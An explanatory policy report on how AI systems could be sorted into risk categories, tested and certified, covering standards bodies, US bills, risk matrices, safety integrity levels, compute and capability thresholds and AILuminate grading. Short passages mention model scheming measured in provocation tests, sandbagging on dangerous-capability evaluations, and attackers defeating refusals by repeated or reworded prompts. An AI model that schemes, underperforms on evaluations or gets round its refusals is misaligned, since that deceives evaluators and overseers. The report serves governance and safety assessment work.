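# Graded risk ratings and third-party certification for AI systems under national standards bodies

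## What standards bodies, accreditors and certifiers do

Graded certification is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence. A national standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States or BSI in the United Kingdom, would define risk categories and the tests for each. Developers would have to disclose certain facts about their systems. Officially approved outside evaluators would check each system, and a certifier would publish the result. People often confuse the parts of that result. The risk category describes how much harm the system could do without its safeguards. The grade reflects how well the system did once its test results and safeguards are considered. The assurance level describes how deep and independent the checking was.

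Supporters of graded risk ratings and certification for AI borrow most of the procedures, and the vocabulary, from older industries. The umbrella term is conformity assessment, which the two main international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, define as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a study of what AI can learn from standards in banking, workplace safety and medicine, lists the means as testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation.

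### From a written requirement to a certificate

For an electric kettle sold in Britain, for example, committees of engineers, manufacturers and consumer representatives agree the safety requirements, and BSI publishes them as a British Standard. The standard sets limits, such as how much current may leak to the outer casing, and a test for each limit, including one for a kettle switched on empty. At this stage BSI has published the requirements but has not checked any kettles against them.

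The kettle manufacturer sends samples to a test laboratory. Anyone can call themselves a test laboratory, so the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that the laboratory is competent. Its assessors visit, watch staff run tests, look at the calibration records and grant accreditation for a named list of tests. The laboratory overheats the samples, spills water on them and reports the results to a certification body, which UKAS also accredits. A reviewer there who took no part in the testing decides whether the evidence shows that the kettle meets the standard. If it does, the certification body issues a certificate for that model and lets the manufacturer print a mark on the box. It also keeps inspecting the factory, because good samples are weak evidence of the quality of next year's production.

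Regulators, not these organisations, have the statutory power to take a kettle off the shelves. In Britain, those regulators are local trading standards officers and the national product safety office. British law does not require an independent certificate, so a kettle maker may test its own product, declare that it complies and sell it. Manufacturers pay for the certificate because retailers and buyers trust it more than the maker's own declaration.

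One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. BSI runs a certification business alongside its standards work, and many certification bodies own laboratories. The jobs are still distinct, and a proposal for certifying AI is easier to understand once it is clear who would do each one.

Accreditors approve the organizations that issue certificates. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by certification, audit and AI specialists, notes that a certifier will typically need approval from a body such as UKAS, the Standards Council of Canada or the American National Standards Institute's accreditation board before its certificates are taken seriously. Narayanan and colleagues wanted the US government to commission a study on which bodies should accredit AI certifiers, so that different certifiers would apply the same standard in the same way.

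People agree on what a kettle must not do, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute group argues that nobody has settled what AI certification is for. The group says governments must state the objectives first, rather than leave them to a standards committee. That seems right. Engineers can agree on how to measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a political choice, which an unelected committee shouldn't make quietly inside a technical document.

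### Who does the assessing, and what the certificate covers

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft on schemes for AI, distinguishes assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer or provider checks its own system and issues a declaration of conformity. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a direct interest in the system, such as a bank that tests a model before building a service on it. The bank has a strong incentive to find faults that would cost it money, but much less incentive to look for harm to other people. In a third-party assessment, an independent body checks the system. The draft uses "certification" only for third-party assessments, though American legislators use the word far more loosely.

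Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers a particular product or system. A personal certificate attests to the competence of an individual, such as a welder or an auditor. A management-system certificate covers an organisation's policies, division of responsibility, records and way of correcting mistakes. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A developer certified against it has shown an auditor that it runs an orderly process for dealing with AI risk.

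That certificate does not show that any given model is safe, because the audit examines the developer's process and does not require a particular model to reach a particular score. The developer also chooses much of the criteria it is judged by. The ISO/IEC drafters recorded several objections, including that an organisation with a management system defines its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what outsiders would accept. For example, one company might refuse to release a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than one test attempt in a thousand, while another tolerates one in ten. Both could pass the same audit if each wrote down its limit, measured against it and acted on the result. Such certificates also usually run for three years with yearly check-ups, and a developer can release several models between visits.

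Some contributors to the draft wanted to combine the two kinds of certificate as "joint certification", which they called the strongest basis for trust. Others answered that mature product schemes already inspect the manufacturer's quality system, so the new label would only confuse buyers. The dispute is partly about terminology. There is a decent case for checking both, because developers keep changing their systems after the tests, and only a management system governs how they handle each change. But the management certificate is evidence about the developer, so anyone who wants to know about the model needs its test results too.

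Before a product can be certified, someone must write the requirement in a form that a tester can apply. The ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties of an AI system that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, robustness, truthfulness and controllability. Early readers objected that checking them all would take too long. The drafters replied that a scheme would pick only a few, and that a property would probably be dropped if nobody could turn it into a specified requirement, since no one could assess conformity with it. A certificate for an AI system will therefore cover properties that people know how to measure, which may not include the ones that worry them most.

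### What NIST and CAISI may do

NIST is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It does research and publishes guidance, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on how organisations should handle AI risk. It also accredits test laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. In July 2026 it announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the platform will supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. NIST therefore already does some of the jobs in the chain, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fine one that refuses, or stop a release.

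The same limits apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's specialist office for testing advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and kept it inside NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department describing CAISI's task as being industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That is a very small sum compared with the budgets of the companies whose models it tests.

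In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The government had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). An agency and a company can use an unpublished framework for tests between themselves, but it cannot serve as a standard for third-party certification because outside laboratories cannot read it.

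The US government can still block a model. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved. The decision on Mythos and Fable formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but Transformer attributes it to a contest for influence among people close to the president. The office with the testing expertise did not have the power to decide, and the people who did were not applying a published standard.

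Bills in Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal footing, mostly to go on doing voluntary work:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise it within NIST to promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).
- A House discussion draft, which FedScoop describes, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and have the center write voluntary guidelines.
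- A bill that the House Science Committee backed unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) also lets the Secretary study whether to move the center or turn it into an agency of its own.

In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), described it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, and said its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The description suggests, but does not confirm, that the center has left NIST. Its closeness to the White House matters more than its new name because its findings are not binding and depend on their credibility for influence.

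Bodies that write voluntary standards differ from licensing bodies in what happens to those who ignore them. A company can legally ignore NIST guidance unless a contract, purchasing rule or statute requires it to follow the guidance. A licensing body controls what can enter the market. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve the riskiest medical devices before anyone may sell them, and selling one without approval is an offence even if no patient is harmed.

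The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) falls between a voluntary standards body and a licensing authority. It writes and enforces binding standards for American workplaces, but an employer doesn't need an OSHA permit to open. Binding standards can be slow to produce. Speakers at the workshops behind Narayanan and colleagues' study said that OSHA's seven-stage rulemaking can take 10 to 12 years, while ChatGPT had been available for only four years in November 2026. Legislators can try to get both speed and legal force by leaving the technical text to a standards body and attaching legal consequences to it by statute, as the EU's AI Act does with its harmonised standards.

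### S. 3312, an early design

Senator John Thune and five colleagues from both parties proposed an American version of this in November 2023, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, or S. 3312 (U.S. Congress, 2023). The bill combined categories of AI systems, mandatory reports and certification against standards.

It had two classes, high-impact and critical-impact. A high-impact system was one whose developer meant it for decisions on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. A critical-impact system was one for decisions on collecting biometric data without consent, on running critical infrastructure, or in criminal justice. In both classes, the use also had to pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Systems solely for defence or intelligence use were excluded. The classes depended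 on the system's use and not on the model's abilities, so a very capable general chatbot that nobody used for such decisions would have belonged to neither.

The deployer of a high-impact system, meaning the organisation that uses it, would have sent the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report before deployment and every year after that. The report would have covered the system's purpose, input data, testing before release, monitoring afterwards and, where available, performance measures and known limitations. It would have excluded trade secrets and confidential business information, and it would not have led to a certificate.

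Deployers of critical-impact systems had more obligations. They had to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before public release and update it at least every two years. They had 90 days after completing the assessment to send the Secretary a report on it, so a company that finished on the last permitted day could file two months after release. The Secretary could not keep a system off the market based on the report's contents.

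The bill would also require certification. The Secretary would appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people, draw up a three-year plan, and issue standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Each standard would ordinarily take effect six months to a year after it was issued. The deployer would then certify to the Secretary that its own system complied. The bill as introduced calls this "self-certification", which in ISO terms is a first-party declaration.

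| Job | Kettle with an independent certificate | Critical-impact system under S. 3312 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | BSI and its committees | Secretary of Commerce, with an advisory committee |
| Approves the evaluators | UKAS | Nobody |
| Examines the product | Accredited laboratory | The deployer |
| Certifies | Accredited certification body | The deployer |
| Enforces | Trading standards officers, product safety office | Secretary of Commerce; Attorney General in court |

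NIST would have had a limited role, researching ways to mark and trace AI-generated content and to detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems, and recommending how other federal agencies should oversee high-impact systems. Each agency could have adopted the recommendations, adopted them in part or refused them with reasons. The Secretary, not NIST, would have had the legal authority to issue the TEVV standards, but might well have handed the drafting to NIST staff in the same department. No one outside the deployer, including NIST, would have examined a system before it was certified.

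Self-certification has a precedent in American car safety law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The wording of S. 3312 follows the motor vehicle safety statute closely, including the requirement that standards be practicable and "stated in objective terms". The bill barred deployers from issuing a certificate that they would have known was false had they taken reasonable care. Penalties were up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the Secretary could ban deployment for an intentional violation. But self-certification works for cars because the regulator can buy a car and crash it, and because the tests were developed over decades. S. 3312 as introduced gave the Secretary no express power to investigate, and the standards did not exist yet.

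The U.S. Senate Commerce Committee fixed some of this. The version of the bill printed in December 2024 let the Secretary open an investigation, including on a report from a third party, and required the certification plan to include a mechanism for determining compliance. It also dropped "self-certification" from the heading, although the deployer still did the certifying.

The U.S. congressional committee reported the bill on 18 December 2024, but that Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing it. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

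Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act (S. 2615), introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would give NIST a year to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks on AI systems. Developers that ignored the guidelines would face no penalty. An external evaluator could not share owners or employees with the company under review, and would have to show financial independence and technical skill. A committee of up to 20 people would advise on what qualifications evaluators need and whether existing accreditation programs could cover them. The Commerce Department would study whether NIST-accredited laboratories could do the evaluations. The bill would not license evaluators, though some other American bills propose licensing what they call independent verification organizations.

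## Sorting AI systems into risk categories

S. 3312 sorted AI systems by use. Other laws and proposals sort them by capability, the amount of computation used in training, or the size of the developer. Under graded certification, a system's category would determine how much testing it gets, so a dangerous system in a low-risk category could receive a valid certificate after little testing.

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen is a hazard. The size of the risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and what equipment they have. A risk category does not account for safeguards, so a developer cannot move its model to a lower category by training it to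 refuse.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a policy agency in the US Commerce Department, endorsed sorting AI systems by risk in principle in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024). It concluded that tiers keep a company's obligations in proportion to a system's risks and capabilities, but left others to decide the boundaries between tiers. Many commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect safety or rights, and some wanted it for highly capable models, whatever their use. One proposed a "baseline plus" rule, under which every system meets a common minimum and riskier ones do more.

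| Variable | Measure | Who measures it | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The decision or task the system serves | Developer or deployer, by declaration | A trivial tool in a sensitive field | A general model that people put to undeclared uses |
| Capability | Results on tests of dangerous tasks | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | A model that does well on the test but would fail at the real task | Abilities that nobody tested or that the model hid |
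| Training computation | Arithmetic operations in training | Developer; data-centre operators can check | A very large model with harmless skills | A dangerous model that took little computation to train |
| Developer size | Revenue or spending | Accountants | A big firm's harmless models | A small firm's dangerous model |

### Use and developer size

Sorting by use suits systems with a single purpose. The EU's AI Act bases most of its risk classes on use. A securities industry association told NTIA that audits should concentrate on hiring, lending, insurance underwriting and education admissions, a list similar to the high-impact uses in S. 3312. In these fields, the deployer knows what the system is for, and courts can already recognise the harm under discrimination law.

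General-purpose models are hard to sort into risk categories. A recruiter who pastes 300 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten has turned it into a hiring tool, and the chatbot's developer may never find out. A rule that covers all software used in "employment" also covers a program that books interview rooms. S. 3312 avoided this by requiring that the system also pose a significant risk to rights or safety. Someone then has to judge whether the risk is significant, usually the company that would prefer the lower category.

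Developer size is the easiest variable to measure because companies already keep accounts. The *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic's proposal for federal law (2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial thresholds indicate who can afford to comply, but they are poor evidence of danger. A start-up with 20 staff could adapt a powerful, freely downloadable model for virology and stay far below both dollar amounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that general thresholds based on the developer are mostly undesirable.

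No single variable can sort AI systems for every hazard. LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out in comments on a draft of the California report that a policy against algorithmic discrimination covers different systems from a policy against cyberattacks. A sensible scheme could sort systems by use to address discrimination and by capability to address cyberattacks, so one system could fall into two categories.

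### A hiring tool and a coding agent on the same grid

Organisations often compare different kinds of hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. An organisation following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework collects the information needed for such a matrix. It records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact and decides how much risk it will tolerate (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*).

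Suppose a hiring tool screens 500,000 applicants a year and unfairly rejects 2% of them, or 10,000 people. If each loses $2,000 in delayed or lower pay, the harm is $20 million a year.

Suppose a general-purpose coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, has no safeguards. Analysts estimate a 1 in 200 chance each year that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital network, at a cost of $5 billion. The grid below multiplies a severity score by a likelihood score.

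| Loss if it happens | Under 1 in 1,000 a year (1) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 (2) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 (3) | Over 1 in 10 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| $100 million to $10 billion (3) | 3 | **6: coding agent** | 9 | 12 |
| $1 million to $100 million (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8: hiring tool** |
| Under $1 million (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The grid wrongly scores the hiring tool higher than the coding agent. The hiring tool's expected loss is about $20 million a year, and the coding agent's is $25 million ($5 billion divided by 200).

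The figures are invented, but the fault is well known. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating, and described range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. The coding agent's cell covers expected losses from $100,000 a year ($100 million at 1 in 1,000) to $100 million a year ($10 billion at 1 in 100). The hiring tool's cell covers the same range, so the scores of 6 and 8 do not show which risk is bigger.

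Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices perform worst, and can do worse than chance, when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, which is true of much of what people worry about with AI.

Defenders reply that matrices are for screening and discussion, and that nobody should use one to choose between risks scored 6 and 8. They also say that better design removes the worst errors. Cox's design rules include never letting a top-rated cell share an edge with a bottom-rated one. It also helps to make each band the same multiple of the one below, on both axes, and to add the scores instead of multiplying them. Both replies are fair, but even well-designed matrices still compress different risks into the same rating.

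The matrix needs the same data as a proper calculation, which its defenders also criticize for needing data that nobody has. They are right that nobody has the data for the coding agent. If the real chance of the hospital attack could be anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000, the agent's score could range from 9 to 3. An assessor should at least show that range, and use the upper end to set the category when the possible harm is very large.

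Expected loss is also not the only thing that counts. A government may reasonably care more about a small chance of losing a hospital network than about a smaller but certain loss with the same expected value. The grid stops working if this preference is taken to the extreme. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and every such model would land in the top category. British safety regulation handles extreme cases by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer can use that rule to decide when to stop adding safeguards, but it doesn't help sort models into categories.

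The coding agent also poses more than one hazard. It might delete a customer's files, or a small firm might use it to build its own CV filter. Assessors usually classify a system by its highest-scoring hazard, and a general-purpose system has so many uses that at least one hazard will probably score high.

### Turning a hazard into a required reliability

Chemical plants and railways use a more exact scale. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of failure probabilities, measured one way for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another way for equipment that works constantly.

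| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An engineer sets a shutdown system's safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from the hazard. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst about once in ten years without protection, and the plant's owner and regulator will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail no more than once in 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. A higher level also brings stricter checking, a point the engineering association IEEE made to NTIA about integrity levels in general.

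Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the safety levels that AI companies set for themselves, and think equivalent industry standards are worth developing. They doubt that many of the quantitative methods will transfer.

Part of this calculation looks feasible for AI models. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon corresponds to the shutdown system, and each dangerous request corresponds to an occasion when that system is needed. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000, the upper limit for SIL 3, therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a computer can run in an afternoon.

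But an AI system, unlike a pressure vessel, might look for ways around its shutdown system. If a refusal fails at random once in 1,000 attempts, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Real failures aren't random, because a wording that works once tends to keep working. The failure rate measured on test prompts could therefore be far too low for a determined attacker.

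An hourly failure rate is no easier to verify. To show that an unsupervised coding agent has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, a tester needs about 30 million hours without such a failure, which would take one copy 3,400 years. A hundred thousand copies could log those hours in under two weeks, but they would mostly do so after release. Their hours also would not be independent, because copies of one model share the same faults.

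IEC 61508 addresses a version of this problem in ordinary software, which does not wear out but fails whenever conditions trigger a bug. For software, the standard relies mainly on development and verification methods that get stricter at each level. Some of these methods involve proving properties of the code mathematically, and Feakins and colleagues expect those to work poorly on general-purpose neural networks.

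The starting frequency is also missing. Plant engineers have records of burst vessels, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so nobody can calculate how reliable the refusals need to be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws a similar contrast between AI and aviation, where historical data and known failure modes let people quantify the risk.

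Even good results are hard to place on the scale. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This more than tenfold reduction would nominally be enough for SIL 1, but the tests were built to provoke scheming, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

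Some AI hazards can be measured. A hiring tool makes hundreds of thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can compare its rejection rates for different groups. A company can count how often a coding agent deletes the wrong files. A standards body could set numerical bands for failures like these now, but it would have to classify catastrophic misuse and loss of control on some other basis.

### Training computation

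Regulators have mostly sorted AI systems by the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train them. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

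*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the two best-known thresholds for training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a model can be dangerous in biology at a fraction of the size of a chatbot.

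The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now looks too high. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He had access to the real figures. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to an Anthropic clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

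A rule that certified only models above 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year, though it might still have covered the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more. If so, a law that places duties on companies would still have applied to Anthropic. A certificate covers only one model, so a misplaced threshold is a bigger problem for certification than for such a law.

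As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed computation threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can be matched two years later with about 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast.

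Developers can also deliberately keep a model below a training-computation threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or give a model more computation when it runs. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* surveys places any obligation on computation at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for a measure that includes it. Such a measure would be more complete, but a certifier would struggle to apply it before release because users decide how long a model works on a problem.

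A lower compute threshold covers more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, objected in November 2026 that a 10²⁵ cutoff would burden smaller companies and help richer rivals. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff. Kaplan's statement suggests that gap is smaller for many frontier models. Anthropic also avoids much of the problem by adding its money test, but this would miss the small virology start-up.

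There is still a good case for classifying AI systems by the computation used to train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring computation, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. Large training runs are also easier to trace because only a few firms make advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold can trigger an audit or risk assessment before training starts. Capability tests can't be used that early because they need a trained model.

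The California report advises against categorizing models by training computation alone. Training computation works best as a threshold above which a model must undergo capability tests, and the results determine its category. Some models below the threshold also need testing, such as those that score close to a certified frontier model on public benchmarks.

The leading laboratories have recently discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. However, as Kaplan explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn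 to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

### Capability thresholds as categories

A capability threshold categorizes a model by something dangerous it can do. The developer chooses a way harm could occur, names the ability that would make it much easier, and decides in advance what test result will count as having that ability. The main AI companies already do this in their safety frameworks, which call for stronger security and limits on release when a model crosses a threshold.

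The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of how much a model helps novices carry out a biological attack. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. This measures the hazard more directly than counting the operations used to train the model, and it separates what the model adds from what people could already do with a search engine.

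These trials are slow, and small ones give imprecise results. Suppose there are 50 novices in each group, and three succeed without the model and nine with it, a rise from 6% to 18%. The true rise could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 25 percentage points. If the standard sets the threshold at ten points, this trial can't establish whether the model exceeds it. The standard has to specify in advance how to classify the model in that case. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the model should go in the higher category until a larger trial shows otherwise.

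Developers can also miss a model's abilities altogether. Barrett and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, among the risks to plan for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk a system might pose. That is a good reason to keep the computation threshold alongside tests, which are still needed because they are the only direct evidence of what a model can do.

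The tests are also becoming outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from the evaluation organisation METR, that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A threshold test written in January could therefore be too easy by the summer.

Some definitions compare models with each other. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the "covered frontier models" in the White House's unpublished testing framework as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Such a definition is easy to keep current, but as the frontier advances, a model drops out of the category without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed description of the dangerous ability avoids this problem but is hard to draft. The Institute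 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises OpenAI's legislative proposal for leaving threshold definitions and measurement methods underspecified.

### Who could move a system between categories

At present the developer usually decides which risk category a system belongs in. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerned a single model and the filing concerned where the company's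 research was heading.

Anthropic deserves credit for moving itself to a higher risk category before its current models required it. A certification scheme could not rely on companies to do this voluntarily, because another company with the same evidence might wait. The scheme would also have to state whether it classifies models or research programmes, and whether a forecast is enough to change a classification.

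Several proposals would have governments or expert panels set or review the rules. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a standing panel of experts and regulators that could quickly revise limits. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

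Most of these proposals concern where to set the threshold between categories. Reclassifying a single system is a separate decision and needs to be faster. A model might need a higher category after an incident, after a new trial, or because someone has connected it to laboratory equipment. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it is not one.

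The natural division of work is for the standards body to write the criteria and for a public agency to classify each system using the evaluators' evidence. The agency should be able to move a system to a higher risk category immediately and ask for fuller tests afterwards. It should wait for those tests before moving a system to a lower category, because a mistake there could lead to deaths, while a mistaken move up delays the developer and costs it money. Under this rule, officials would have little reason to lower a system's category, so the developer needs a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. In the United States, NIST could already write the criteria, but Congress would have to give an agency the power to apply them over a developer's objections.

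## Turning test results into a grade

To produce a grade, a standards body has to choose the hazards and the tests, score the answers, set the cut-offs between grades, combine the hazard scores into one result and state how uncertain that result is. The most developed public example is AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks (standardised tests) from the non-profit MLCommons. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people joined the AILuminate working group, so some of the companies that helped design the benchmarks also have their own systems tested on them.

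### Hazards, tests and scores

AILuminate's main safety test covers 12 hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes half of them for practice and keeps 12,000 back for the official test, an average of 1,000 per hazard. Each test item is one prompt and one answer. A model could therefore earn a good grade without anyone testing how it behaves as a coding agent working for hours on a company's servers.

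Most other benchmarks have gaps too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. About a third documented the limits of their coverage. A certifier should print the untested hazards next to the grade, because many buyers will otherwise assume that "Very Good" covers every hazard.

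MLCommons uses several AI models to judge whether each answer violates its written guidelines. It keeps the rule for combining their judgments secret so that developers can't exploit it. The score is the percentage of answers that violate the guidelines, so 360 violations in 12,000 answers gives a score of 3%.

A pass-or-fail rate counts a crude insult and a usable recipe for nerve gas as one violation each. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on such rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A standards body could ask specialists to define the levels for each hazard. For weapons, the levels might be public background information, help with one difficult step, and a complete method.

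The AI judges also make mistakes. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that describes the benchmark, MLCommons tuned them to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, at the cost of many false alarms. Suppose a share *p* of a system's answers is truly unsafe, and the judges miss a share *m* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flag a share *f* of the safe ones. The measured score is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

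If *f* is 1%, a perfectly safe system scores 1%.

### Setting the cut-offs

AILuminate sets most of its cut-offs relative to a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

| Grade | Violating answers | Cut-offs in the 2025 draft jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
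| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference score | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times the reference | Over 46.3% |

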